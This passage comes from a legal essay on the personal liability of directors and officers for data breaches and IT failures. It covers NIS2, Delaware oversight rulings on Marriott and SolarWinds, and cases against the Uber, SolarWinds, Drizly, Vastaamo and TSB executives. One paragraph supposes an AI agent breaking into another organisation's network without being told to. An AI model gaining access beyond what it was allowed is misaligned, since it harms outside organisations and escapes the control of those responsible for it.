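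None of these laws, by its own terms, lets an injured outsider claim damages from the manager. British fines go to the state, and a ban provides no compensation. In Germany any damages go to the organisation, and the position in the Netherlands seems similar. Absolute Security, a Dutch vendor, writes that regulators fine the organisation under NIS2, while a shareholder or liquidator could pursue a director for mismanagement.

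Suppose a German supplier of hospital software leaks patients' files and owes the patients €3 million. If its chief executive was negligent, the company can try to recover the money from her, but section 38 does not let the patients collect from her directly, even if the company goes bankrupt before paying them. The company's administrator could then sue her, but the patients would have to share any money recovered with the company's other creditors.

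These laws could still help outsiders indirectly. Chief Justice Bird's test in *Frances T.* requires that the manager accepted a delegated duty, and a statement of responsibilities is good evidence of that, though it cannot prove that the company owed the injured person a duty. In an American suit, a certificate signed by the chief executive might also help to show what she knew about security, or at least what she had told the state she knew.

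### The manager without the budget

Critics of named responsibility fear that companies will use it to find scapegoats. A board can put a security chief's name on a form without giving him the money or authority to do the job. Even an honest regulator may then pursue him first because his name is on the form.

Several of the laws guard against this. Under the Online Safety Act, the named manager must be someone who could reasonably be expected to ensure compliance, and NIS2 requires those who represent an essential entity to have the power to make it comply. The NIS2 ban reaches only people at chief executive level or its equivalent. In Britain, a chief executive who delegates responsibility for technology to a colleague must still oversee the colleague's work, and the colleague can mount a defence by showing that the chief executive refused a reasonable request for money.

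New York formally gives the security chief less protection, since he must sign whether or not he controls the budget, but the signature may strengthen his position. Suppose the security chief of a New York insurer asks for $400,000 to repair an exposed server and the chief executive refuses. If the server puts the insurer in material breach of Part 500, he can refuse to sign the certificate. She must then pay for the repair or tell the state, in a document she signs herself, what is wrong and when she will fix it. She could also replace him, but his successor would have the same reason to refuse.

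## Whether a security failure is a breach of law or a business risk

The outcome of a shareholders' suit in Delaware can depend on whether a cybersecurity rule like New York's applies to the company. Delaware's judges let directors weigh business risks but not choose to break the law. Weak security may be a business risk, if the company bought less protection than it turned out to need, or a breach of law, if it disobeyed a statute specifying what it had to protect. In two rulings about major cyberattacks, on the hotel company Marriott and the software company SolarWinds, the Court of Chancery found no breach of law that the directors had knowingly allowed.

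### Marriott and the Starwood database

In September 2016 Marriott bought Starwood, a rival hotel group, for $13 billion. Intruders had been inside Starwood's reservation database since July 2014, and nobody noticed them until two years after the purchase. In November 2018 Marriott announced that the break-in had exposed the data of up to 500 million guests, including passport numbers and payment card details. In *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson* (2021), Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed a pension fund's derivative suit against Marriott's directors and several executives.

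Marriott's directors ranked cybersecurity as the company's top risk for 2016, yet ordered no specific check of Starwood's security before the purchase. Five days after the companies signed the deal, Starwood disclosed malicious software in the payment systems of 54 hotels. Marriott's board did not learn of this before the purchase closed.

In February 2017 the chief information officer, Bruce Hoffmeister, told the board that Starwood's standards did not require hotels to follow the card industry's security rules or to use tokenization, which replaces a card number with a meaningless code. He described recommendations from the consulting firm PwC and said that work on tokenization would start immediately. The full board next heard about Starwood's systems a year later. At that point, managers expected to finish moving the systems to Marriott's standards by September 2019. An alert exposed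 the intruders in September 2018.

The fund argued that Marriott had broken several laws. Will replied that the card industry's rules are not law, because card companies and banks impose them by contract. The Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, does apply to data security, but the complaint did not show that the directors knew what the commission required or knew that Marriott was falling short.

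The fund also accused Marriott of breaking state laws that require companies to notify customers of a breach, because the board learned of malicious software on September 18 and the company did not tell the public until November 30. Will answered that finding malicious software is different from finding that someone has reached personal data. Marriott discovered on November 19 that personal data had been reached, and announced it 11 days later. A federal court had already let customers sue the company over the delay, but those claims were not against the directors.

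Britain's data protection regulator had fined Marriott £18.4 million for breaking European data protection law. The fine did not help the fund, because its complaint contained nothing to suggest that the directors had knowingly allowed the violation. Proof that a company broke the law is therefore not enough to hold its directors liable in Delaware.

Ignorance of the law works as a defence here, though it is normally a poor excuse. Hoffmeister told the directors what protection was missing, and they were safer from liability because he did not add that any law required it. A security chief who wants a board to act should therefore name the rule. If the chief writes only that the hospital-records company's server is open to the internet, the directors can treat the repair as a business decision, which they can't easily do if the memo adds that this breaks federal rules on patients' records.

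Will conceded that Marriott's repair plan "was probably too slow" in hindsight. But managers had told the board they were dealing with the problem, and a failed attempt to fix something is rarely bad faith. She did not assess the decision to buy Starwood without checking its security, because the fund sued about ten weeks after the three-year time limit. That decision was probably the fund's best evidence of carelessness, though carelessness alone would not have defeated the directors' exculpation clause.

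### SolarWinds and 26 months without a discussion

SolarWinds' board had done much less. The company sells Orion, network management software that needs access to its customers' systems. According to the complaint in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2022), as early as January 2019 Russian hackers got into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion. They hid malicious code in its updates, which customers then installed. The attack affected up to 18,000 customers, including the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. SolarWinds' shares lost almost 40% of their value after it disclosed the attack in December 2020.

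The full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months since the company's stock market listing. It had left the subject to two committees. One heard a briefing from managers in February 2019 and planned a further discussion for January 2020, but never held it. The other discussed the subject in April 2020, if minutes that the company produced late are accurate. Neither reported to the full board. Until at least November 2019, the company was using the password "solarwinds123", which an outsider had to point out to its technical staff. The complaint did not allege that anyone told the directors about it.

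To show a breach of law, the shareholders relied on guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and a guide from the New York Stock Exchange. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock held that neither was "positive law", meaning binding rules such as statutes and regulations. The SEC's guidance covered what companies tell investors about cyber risk and did not specify how they must secure their systems.

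The remaining argument was that the directors had consciously neglected a known duty. Glasscock thought the long silence should have worried a prudent director. But the committees were real, one of them had certainly discussed the subject, and neither had received a specific warning. He called the reporting system "subpar", but that was a failure of care, and SolarWinds' exculpation clause protected the directors from liability even for gross negligence. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in one paragraph, for the reasons Glasscock had given.

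Marriott's directors won partly because managers kept them informed about security. That outcome is in tension with the one in SolarWinds, where the directors won partly because nobody kept them informed.

### The company as the victim of a crime

Both judges stressed that a criminal had caused the harm. "Marriott was the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator," Will wrote. Glasscock reasoned that shareholders must connect the company's loss to something the board did or failed to do, and that in earlier cases the company had usually broken the law itself, as Blue Bell allegedly did with its ice cream. He wasn't sure that the connection was close enough when an outsider committed the crime. He also regarded how much to spend on keeping criminals out as a business risk, unless a statute or regulation settles the question.

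A company that suffers a break-in is the victim of a crime, which is a good reason not to blame its directors for every burglary. But a victim can also have broken the law, as Marriott's British fine shows. Security exists to stop criminals, so it would be odd if a criminal's success always excused the people who neglected it. In *Frances T.*, for example, the intruder's crime did not end the negligence claim against the directors.

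The hackers also used SolarWinds to get into other organisations. Glasscock called this "a peculiar kind of business risk", because online software companies depend on customers trusting them with access, and he described cybersecurity as mission critical for such businesses. SolarWinds' customers also bore losses but had no say in its security budget, which weakens the usual case for leaving such risks to the board.

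### When the company's own system does the damage

The argument about victims does not apply when no criminal is involved. CrowdStrike, for example, could not blame a hacker for its faulty update. Its directors would still have a strong defence in an oversight suit, because releasing a badly tested update may be negligent, or a breach of contract, without violating any statute or regulation. The Boeing door-plug ruling confirmed that even in a heavily regulated industry, shareholders must show what the directors knew.

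An AI agent that breaks into another organisation's network comes closer to a breach of law. Computer crime statutes forbid unauthorised access, but they generally require intent, and it is unclear whose intent would count if nobody told the agent to break in. If the directors read a report of one break-in and changed nothing, a judge could more easily infer that they consciously disregarded the risk of a second.

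Some companies also use AI to look for intruders and decide which alerts people see. Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that this does not change the bad-faith standard. Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that the software never raised. But if they learn that the software is missing attacks, that is a red flag, and an unexplained drop in alerts might be one too.

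### When the law names the safeguard

Zurn's contrast between grey business risks and black-and-white legal ones does not fit data security well, because much of the law on data security is also grey. American regulators require "reasonable" security and European law requires "appropriate" measures, so a director can honestly believe that a mediocre system complies.

That belief is harder to hold when a rule names the required safeguard. After hackers took data on 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, regulators accused it of breaking the federal Safeguards Rule. The law firm Faruqi & Faruqi notes that Equifax had stored sensitive information in plain text. Since 2023 that rule, which covers many financial firms other than banks, has generally required them to encrypt customers' information. It also requires that the board receive a written report on the firm's security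 and compliance with the rule at least once a year. A director who reads in that report that the files are unencrypted, and does nothing, is in a much worse position than Marriott's directors were. New York's Part 500 and the national laws that implement NIS2 could supply similar evidence.

Voluntary standards are less useful to shareholders. Patrick Meson, an in-house lawyer at an investment bank, points out that no federal statute sets rules for how companies govern their AI systems. He argues that a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology has become mandatory in effect. The framework may well influence what a court considers reasonable in a negligence case. But breaking the card industry's rules was not a breach of law in *Sorenson*, so ignoring a voluntary framework is unlikely to be one.

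A legal command is clearest when it is an order addressed to a single company. In 2012 Facebook, now Meta, agreed with the Federal Trade Commission to stop sharing users' data without their consent. According to WHYY's *Settlement reached in investors’ lawsuit against Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg*, shareholders alleged that the company later violated the order by selling data to commercial partners and removing required privacy notices. Meta's directors could hardly argue that no binding rule existed or that a hacker was responsible for the alleged sales. This helps explain why the Meta claim reached trial when the Marriott and SolarWinds claims did not.

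A pending case may test this question for health records. *UnitedHealth Investor Suit Alleges Security, Governance Lapses* (Tozzi and Voreacos, 2026) describes a complaint that shareholders amended in August. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth's board ignored risks for years, and it cites former insiders' accounts of cybersecurity at a business the company had bought. That business later suffered the largest healthcare data breach on record in the United States. The facts resemble Marriott's, but federal rules require companies that handle patients' records to assess risks to those records and control who has access. The suit also covers Medicare billing, so the court might decide it without saying much about security.

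### The suits that settled

Some shareholder suits over data breaches have recovered money. Yahoo's former leaders settled a derivative suit for $29 million, which The D&O Diary (2019), a blog on directors' liability, called the first significant recovery in a case of this kind. Equifax's leaders followed with a $32.5 million settlement, which a federal judge preliminarily approved in February 2020 (Mealey's, 2020).

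| Company | Outcome of the derivative suit | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Wyndham | Dismissed | None |
| Target | Dismissed | None |
| Home Depot | Dismissed, then settled during an appeal | $1.125 million in lawyers' fees |
| Wendy's | Settled before a ruling on dismissal | $950,000 in lawyers' fees, plus reforms |
| Yahoo | Settled | $29 million |
| Equifax | Settled | $32.5 million |
| Marriott | Dismissed | None |
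| SolarWinds | Dismissed | None |
| Meta | Settled during trial | $190 million |

The Yahoo suit was mostly about concealment. According to BLB&G's *Oklahoma Firefighters Pension and Retirement System v. Eric Brandt et al*, an account by some of the shareholders' lawyers, Yahoo knew by December 2014 that hackers had taken data on more than 500 million users, but did not tell the users. In July 2016 it agreed to sell its main business to Verizon for $4.83 billion and assured Verizon that it knew of no security incidents. When the truth came out, Verizon cut the price by $350 million. The shareholders also alleged that some of the defendants had sold their own shares before the public knew.

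The Yahoo settlement is a poor guide to the liability of a board that was merely slow to improve security, because directors may not treat lying to a buyer as a business risk to be weighed. The price cut also gave the shareholders an unusually clear measure of the company's loss.

A settlement shows that the defendants or their insurers preferred paying to continuing the case. If the Yahoo claim was worth $350 million, paying $29 million made sense as long as the chance of losing was above about 8%, even before counting legal costs. The defendants denied wrongdoing, and insurers paid. The lawyers received $10.6 million, part of it for related litigation, which left about $18.4 million for Yahoo's successor company. Home Depot's directors settled after they had won. *Appeal in Home Depot Data Breach Derivative Action Results in Settlement* (Mintz, 2017) called that settlement "victory of a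 sort" for the shareholders.

A settlement does not establish whether the directors broke their duty or bind a judge in a later case. Insurance Journal reported that Meta's insurers also paid and that the company admitted nothing. The Equifax settlement is an even weaker guide to Delaware law because Equifax is a Georgia corporation.

### The ruling that would settle the question

Glasscock said he could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors were liable for failing in bad faith to monitor a business risk, but he did not have to decide the point. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his reasons and left the question open too. To decide it, the court would need a case in which directors knew about a serious weakness that no law required them to fix, consciously did nothing, and a hacker then exploited it. SolarWinds might have been that case if a memo about the password had reached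 the board and the minutes had shown the directors moving on without acting on it.

The court would also have to decide what counts as knowing about a breach of law when the statute requires only reasonable security. If directors must know that a regulator would call their system unreasonable, very few will be liable. The court could instead rule that it is enough for their own security chief to have told them the system was unreasonable, in which case many more boards will have to act on such warnings.

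The best rule would depend on whether the directors made a decision. Suppose the hospital-records company's board hears that the repair costs $400,000, compares that with the chance of a breach, and decides to wait three weeks. It has taken a business risk, and a judge should leave that decision alone unless the law required an immediate repair. A board that knows its business depends on security but refuses to discuss the memo has not weighed the risk. The bad-faith standard already protects directors who try and fail, so also requiring a breach of law would mainly protect those who knew about the danger and chose to do nothing.

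## What happened to officers after security failures

After a breach, prosecutors and regulators can pursue an officer without the board's permission and without proving bad faith towards shareholders. Their best-known cases are against the security chiefs of Uber and SolarWinds, the chief executives of an alcohol delivery service and a Finnish therapy provider, and a British bank's head of technology. Of the five, only Joseph Sullivan of Uber has a criminal conviction that still stands.

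### Joseph Sullivan and the payment to Uber's hackers

In November 2016 Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer and a former federal prosecutor, testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating an earlier breach at the company. Ten days later he learned that hackers had copied data on about 57 million passengers and drivers. His team paid them $100,000 through Uber's "bug bounty" programme, which normally rewards people who report security flaws. The hackers also signed agreements that falsely stated they had not taken or stored any data. Uber did not tell the FTC or the people affected until a year later, when a new chief executive disclosed the breach and dismissed Sullivan.

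A jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing that someone has committed a serious crime and concealing it. He faced up to eight years in prison, according to Baker Botts' *Ninth Circuit Upholds Conviction of Former Uber Security Chief Joseph Sullivan*. Judge William Orrick sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine.

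Sullivan challenged the jury instructions on appeal. He argued that jurors should have had to find a "nexus", or connection, between his conduct and the FTC's proceeding. He also argued that if his crime was withholding information, prosecutors had to prove he had a duty to disclose it (Bloomberg Law's *Uber's Ex-Security Officer Can't Shake Obstruction Conviction* (2025)). The Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments and upheld the convictions on March 13, 2025. McKeown's opinion in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025) describes his conduct as an effort to cover up a major breach while the FTC was investigating Uber. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* quotes her comment that the verdict "underscores the importance of transparency even in failure situations".

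The judges amended the opinion that November and refused a rehearing by a larger panel (McKeown, 2025, *Order and Amended Opinion*). Sullivan then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the obstruction statute requires a nexus, because two other federal appeals courts had held that it does. On June 29, 2026, the justices refused to hear the case (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026, *Order List*). This leaves his convictions in place but does not settle the disagreement between the lower courts.

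The jury convicted Sullivan of covering up the breach, not of failing to prevent it. If he had told the FTC about the hackers in November 2016, prosecutors would have had no cover-up to charge, however weak Uber's security had been. The case is therefore a poor precedent for punishing negligent oversight, though companies often cite it as a warning to security chiefs.

### Timothy Brown and a statement on a website

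The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Brown, in October 2023. The law firm Alston & Bird describes the suit as the SEC's first formal action against a chief information security officer. It was also the first civil fraud case the agency had litigated over what a public company said about its cybersecurity.

SolarWinds had published a "security statement" on its website that described strong password and access controls. The SEC alleged that Brown knew the statement was untrue. In a 2018 presentation he had written that the company's security left its critical assets "very vulnerable". The SEC had to show only that the company and Brown had misled investors about the security, not that the security was negligently poor.

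The agency also made an argument that would have come much closer to punishing bad security. Public companies must have adequate "internal accounting controls", and the SEC claimed that these included controls on who could get into SolarWinds' computer systems. Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected this in July 2024 because he read the phrase as covering financial accounting. He also dismissed the claims about what SolarWinds told investors after the attack. Only the claims based on the website statement survived, and Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) calls these a "narrow slice" of the fraud claims.

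Even those claims were hard to prove. Brown had not drafted the statement, and SolarWinds published it for customers nearly a year before its stock market listing. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* points out that the company had no public investors to deceive at the time. But the statement stayed on the website after the listing, which weakens the defence based on timing.

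In July 2025 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle in principle, subject to approval by the SEC's commissioners. On November 20 the SEC instead dropped the case "with prejudice", which means it cannot bring the same claims again. Its announcement, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), attributes the decision to the agency's "discretion". The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* mentions the 2024 ruling just before stating the agency's conclusion that dismissal is appropriate. But that ruling was already a year old when the SEC agreed to settle, so it does not explain the change of mind. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the filing gives no other explanation.

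SolarWinds called the outcome a "vindication", according to *The Sun Sets on the SolarWinds Lawsuit by the SEC* (Sivesind, 2025). The 2024 ruling vindicated the company on most of the claims. On the remaining claims, no court decided whether Brown had misled anyone.

### James Cory Rellas and the order that follows him

Rellas was a co-founder and chief executive of Drizly, an alcohol delivery service. In 2018 an employee posted login details for the company's cloud servers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and strangers used the servers to mine cryptocurrency. In 2020 an intruder got into an executive's GitHub account, found more login details there, and copied data on about 2.5 million customers. NBC DFW reported that the FTC said Drizly and Rellas had known about the security problems for two years and had not done enough about them.

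The FTC charged Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, with failing to use reasonable security and making false claims about it (Farella Braun + Martel, *Cybersecurity Regulation*). According to the FTC's complaint, Rellas had hired senior executives for departments such as finance and marketing, but nobody senior to run security. He settled "individually and as an officer of Drizly" (FTC, *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment*, 2022) and paid no fine.

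For ten years, Rellas must set up a security programme at any business he joins that collects data on more than 25,000 people. The duty applies if he is its majority owner, its chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security. The FTC explained that executives often move between companies "notwithstanding blemishes on their track record". The commissioners voted 4-0 to finalise the order in January 2023.

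The order requires little more of Rellas than the law already requires of the companies he might run, because the FTC treats unreasonable security as an unfair practice. Its main effect is to expose him to penalties if he fails again. The FTC usually cannot fine anyone for a first unfair practice of this kind, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of an order. If Rellas took over the hospital-records company and left its server open to the internet, the FTC could seek penalties from him personally. An equally careless chief executive with no order against her would probably face only an order like his.

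Commissioner Christine Wilson supported the case against Drizly but objected to naming Rellas. The chief executive of a large company has to divide his attention among many problems, and she thought the FTC was substituting its own judgment for the company's about which to prioritize. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, and Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya replied that running a big company does not excuse a chief executive from putting legal duties first. On the facts alleged, Khan and Bedoya have the better argument, because Rellas could have hired someone else to manage security after the first incident.

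The Record's *FTC seeks action against Drizly — and its CEO — for cybersecurity failures* called it unusual for the FTC to sanction a chief executive personally, and the agency has rarely done so since. Its later settlements over security failures at Marriott and GoDaddy bound only the companies. In 2024 the government sued Kyle Robertson, former chief executive of the online mental health company Cerebral, on the FTC's behalf, but that complaint was mainly about sharing patients' data with advertisers.

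### Ville Tapio and the Vastaamo therapy notes

Vastaamo ran psychotherapy clinics in Finland. From November 2017 to March 2019 its patient database, which included notes of therapy sessions, was open to the internet. An intruder then deleted the database and left a ransom message. In 2020 an extortionist demanded money from the company and from individual patients, and published some of the notes. The theft affected tens of thousands of people, according to Victim Support Finland's *Vastaamo Case from the Victim Perspective*.

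Finnish prosecutors charged Tapio, the former chief executive of Vastaamo, with a data protection offence. They alleged that he had failed to protect patient records, intentionally or through gross negligence (Arthur Cox's *Criminal Sanction for Data Protection Issues*). In April 2023 the Helsinki District Court convicted him. It found that Vastaamo had stored patients' details and notes in plain language without adequate encryption, MTV Uutiset reported. The court thought the offence serious enough for prison but suspended the three-month sentence because he had no criminal record. Tapio blamed former staff, according to Bitdefender.

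The Helsinki Court of Appeal acquitted him on December 18, 2025. According to *From GDPR Compliance Failure to Criminal Offence* (Hård af Segerstad, 2026), the court held that failing to use encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) was not an offence because a crime must have a precise definition. The European Union's data protection regulation requires "appropriate" security and mentions these measures only as examples, and Finland's health care rules did not require either at the time.

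The court treated Vastaamo's other weaknesses the same way. It accepted that the firewall was deficient and that nobody had properly organised the administrators' login details. It also found that Tapio had helped to organise the company's IT and had supervised the staff who ran it, so he could not claim that security was somebody else's job. But prosecutors had not shown that he broke a sufficiently clear legal duty, and the court did not need to decide how careless he had been.

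Prosecutors also charged Tapio over the company's failure to report the breach to the data protection authority. The district court acquitted him of that. The appeal court agreed, because the offence covers the security of processing, and reporting a breach is a separate duty.

The deadline to appeal to Finland's Supreme Court was February 16, 2026, and no later ruling appears to be public. Hård af Segerstad asks when a manager could ever be guilty if failures this serious are not enough. He suggests that the law would first have to name the measures it requires. Finland's new cybersecurity statute, which implements NIS2, makes managers more clearly responsible for security, but it may not solve the problem because its duties are also general and the criminal code does not refer to it.

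The acquittal does not protect a company from regulators' fines or patients' compensation claims. But Vastaamo went bankrupt, so its patients were unlikely to receive much, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Finland*. Finland's Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal by the hacker, Aleksanteri Kivimäki, so his sentence of nearly seven years stands (The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*).

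### Carlos Abarca and TSB's failed migration

Abarca's case began with a change of computer systems, not a break-in. TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computers. The Spanish bank Sabadell then bought TSB and decided to move it to a new system, which a Sabadell subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had previously been chief executive of SABIS in Spain.

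The move took place over a weekend in April 2018. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed. The problems affected all 550 branches, and some lasted for months.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) concentrates on a letter of April 5 in which SABIS wrote that it was confident the system would be ready, although some tests were unfinished. SABIS relied on assurances from its own suppliers, several of which contained caveats. Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with its letter, but the directors did not receive the letter. He had not checked whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' assurances, which the regulator described as partly "statements of good intention or expectation".

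TSB had already moved a few services to the new system, and each move had run into trouble, but Abarca did not make sure that the bank formally reassessed SABIS afterwards. In his favour, he had played a key part in postponing the main move from November 2017, and the regulator accepted that he did not intend to go ahead until the system was ready.

The regulator found his conduct "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his job, which is close to a finding of ordinary negligence. It did not accuse him of dishonesty. It fined him £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled early. TSB itself had paid about £48.5 million, nearly 600 times as much. Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* identifies his case as the first for breaching the conduct rules for senior managers.

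### Cases in Asia and Australia

Outside the United States and Europe, officers have more often lost pay or their jobs than been taken to court. In 2018, intruders copied the records of 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, a health group in Singapore. The state-owned company that ran SingHealth's computers dismissed two employees and fined five senior managers, including its chief executive, Bruce Liang. In 2025, the board of the Australian airline Qantas cut the bonus of its chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, by A$250,000 after hackers took data on 5.7 million customers. Park Dae-jun, who ran the South Korean business of the online retailer Coupang, resigned in December 2025 over a leak affecting 33.7 million accounts.

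An employer can do this without proving that an executive broke any duty, so these outcomes are weak evidence about legal liability. A Korean prosecution is more relevant. In January 2020 a Seoul court fined the head of data protection at the travel agency Hana Tour 10 million won, about $8,600, after hackers took data on more than 400,000 customers. Korean law made it a crime to let personal data leak by failing to take required safeguards, so prosecutors did not face the difficulty that later defeated the case against Tapio.

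| Officer | Failure and people affected | Fault alleged | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Sullivan, security chief, Uber | Theft of data on 57 million people | Hiding the breach from the FTC | Conviction; probation and a $50,000 fine | He obstructed an investigation and concealed a felony |
| Timothy Brown, head of security, SolarWinds | Malicious code in updates for up to 18,000 customers | Misleading investors about security | SEC dropped the case | Most claims failed in law; the SEC cited its discretion |
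| James Cory Rellas, chief executive, Drizly | Theft of data on 2.5 million people | Unreasonable security and false claims about it | Ten-year order, by settlement | The FTC wanted the duty to follow him to new companies |
| Ville Tapio, chief executive, Vastaamo | Theft of records on tens of thousands of patients | Failing to protect the records or report the breach | Conviction, then acquittal | No law clearly required the missing safeguards |
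| Carlos Abarca, information chief, TSB | Disruption to many of 5.2 million customers | Poor supervision of a supplier | £81,620 fine, by settlement | He relied on assurances without checking them |
| Head of data protection, Hana Tour | Theft of data on over 400,000 customers | Failing to take required safeguards | Fine of about $8,600 | The law made that failure a crime |
| Bruce Liang, chief executive of SingHealth's IT provider | Theft of records on 1.5 million patients | Collective responsibility as a leader | Financial penalty from his employer | No legal finding against him |
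| Vanessa Hudson, chief executive, Qantas | Theft of data on 5.7 million customers | Shared accountability with other executives | A$250,000 bonus cut | No legal finding against her |

### Concealment and carelessness

Of the six officers in the table whom prosecutors or regulators pursued, four have a sanction that still stands. Only Sullivan's was for concealment, although lawyers often tell executives that the cover-up is more dangerous than the breach. Abarca and the Hana Tour manager were sanctioned for carelessness alone. The order against Rellas rests on both careless security and false claims about it, but it requires him to run a proper security programme in future.

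Concealment attracts the harshest treatment. Sullivan has two felony convictions and could have gone to prison for years, while nobody in the table has a prison sentence in force for careless security. But Abarca's fine was worth about twice as much as Sullivan's.

Much of the difference comes from the available laws. Obstructing a federal investigation is a serious crime whatever the subject, but the United States has no general offence of running an insecure system. Even if prosecutors thought Uber's security was disgraceful, they could have charged Sullivan only with hiding the breach. Cover-ups are also easier to prove. Prosecutors need no expert to explain what is wrong with an agreement in which hackers who took data state that they took none. To prove carelessness, they must show what a competent officer would have done, and Tapio's acquittal shows that even this may not be enough.

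An officer who stays silent about a breach does not always commit a crime. Sullivan was guilty partly because an investigation was under way. Tapio was not criminally liable for Vastaamo's failure to report its breach, because the Finnish offence did not cover such failures.

Abarca's case falls between the two kinds of fault. He unintentionally misled the directors by giving them an assurance he had not properly checked. The Bank of England listed this among his three main failings, along with not reassessing the supplier and not obtaining enough assurance from it.

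Eight cases cannot show whether concealing a breach makes punishment more likely, because a table like this one omits officers who hid breaches and were never caught. Suppose careless security leads to 1,000 breaches and regulators punish two officers for the carelessness, a rate of 0.2%. If 20 officers hide a breach and one is punished, the rate for concealment is 5%, or 25 times as high. If 200 officers hide a breach and one is punished, the rate is 0.5%, or 2.5 times as high. Nobody knows which of these ratios is closer to the truth.

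### Security chiefs and chief executives

Four of the six officers whom governments pursued ran technology, security or data protection, and two were chief executives. This is weak evidence that governments single out technical staff. If each case were equally likely to involve either kind of officer, at least four of the six would involve technical staff about a third of the time. The cases are also not a random sample, because they are famous partly for being unusual.

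Officers of the same company can face different consequences for the same failure. Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, about the breach soon after learning of it. Prosecutors never charged Kalanick, and at Sullivan's sentencing Orrick said he thought Kalanick was just as culpable. At SolarWinds, the SEC's staff warned both Brown and the finance chief that they might recommend charges, but of the two, the agency sued only Brown. TSB's chief executive, Paul Pester, resigned within months of the failed migration, and regulators have announced no penalty against him.

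In all three companies the technical officer faced a case and the chief executive did not, for respectable reasons. Abarca's formal statement of responsibilities put him in charge of the migration and the relationship with SABIS. Brown was responsible for the security that the website described, and Sullivan organised the payment and dealt with the FTC's questions. The decision not to charge Kalanick is the hardest to defend, although prosecutors would have had to prove what he knew about the FTC's investigation and what he meant to hide from it.

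Chief executives became defendants when few or no managers stood between them and security work. Drizly had no senior security executive, and Tapio supervised Vastaamo's IT staff himself. These cases give chief executives an obvious reason to appoint a security chief, which is good for customers, but may also encourage them to avoid security matters afterwards, to customers' detriment.

The complaint that security chiefs are blamed for other people's budget decisions has less support. None of the best-known government prosecutions or fines involved a security chief who had asked for money to fix a serious flaw, been refused, and then been blamed for the breach. Such cases may exist but be less visible, because an officer in that position might settle quietly or lose his job. Shareholders' suits over breaches usually name directors and chief executives.

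### What security chiefs object to

Sivesind describes "a wave of relief through corporate security offices" when the SEC dropped its case against Brown. Security chiefs had opposed the suit from the start, and in 2024 a group of them told the court that it would make their work harder. Part of a security chief's job is to document security problems. They argued that if the SEC could use a frank presentation as evidence of fraud, security staff would write fewer of them, and the people who could pay for repairs would learn less about the problems. They also feared that the threat of personal liability would drive good people out of a profession that already has too few.

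The SEC replied that it was suing over what SolarWinds had told the public, not over Brown's candour inside the company. When it filed the case, its enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, accused SolarWinds and Brown of misrepresenting the company's controls instead of fixing them. The SEC's reply is reasonable, because an honest internal memo is damaging only if the company says something different in public. But it is less satisfactory for a security chief who did not write the public statement and may not have the power to change it. A fairer rule would hold him responsible for statements he wrote or approved, and for failing to object to ones he knew were false.

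Many in the profession also saw Sullivan's conviction as a threat to ordinary decisions made under pressure. Companies pay hackers, often on a lawyer's advice, and a security chief may have only hours to decide. Prosecutors answered that the case was about deceiving the FTC. The conviction supports them, since the jury had to find that Sullivan obstructed the FTC's investigation. A security chief who pays a ransom and promptly tells the regulator is in a very different position.

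British regulators have been more direct about wanting to hold managers accountable for carelessness. Jones (2023), in *PRA fines former TSB CIO under SMCR rules over IT failures*, quotes the view that senior managers have "an essential role to play" in supervising outsourced work. According to NBC DFW, supporters of the Drizly order similarly argued that naming technology executives deters others.

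Funk and Gurland warned in Bloomberg Government that executives faced growing personal liability. Their article appeared eight days after the SEC abandoned its case against Brown, and it does not mention him. The Finnish court acquitted Tapio three weeks later. But the most important decisions of late 2025 about officers accused over security failures mostly favored the officers, except that Sullivan was denied a rehearing.

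## Who pays, and whether personal liability changes conduct

An officer who loses in court often pays nothing herself, because her company can usually pay for her and an insurer often pays when the company cannot. This matters to both sides of the debate over how strict the law should be, because supporters of strict rules think leaders supervise better when they could lose their own money, and opponents think that risk makes them timid.

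### What the company can pay

Indemnification is a company's payment of a leader's legal costs, settlement or judgment. The Delaware Code's *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* (2023), better known as section 145, permits much broader indemnification when an outsider sues than when shareholders sue in the company's name.

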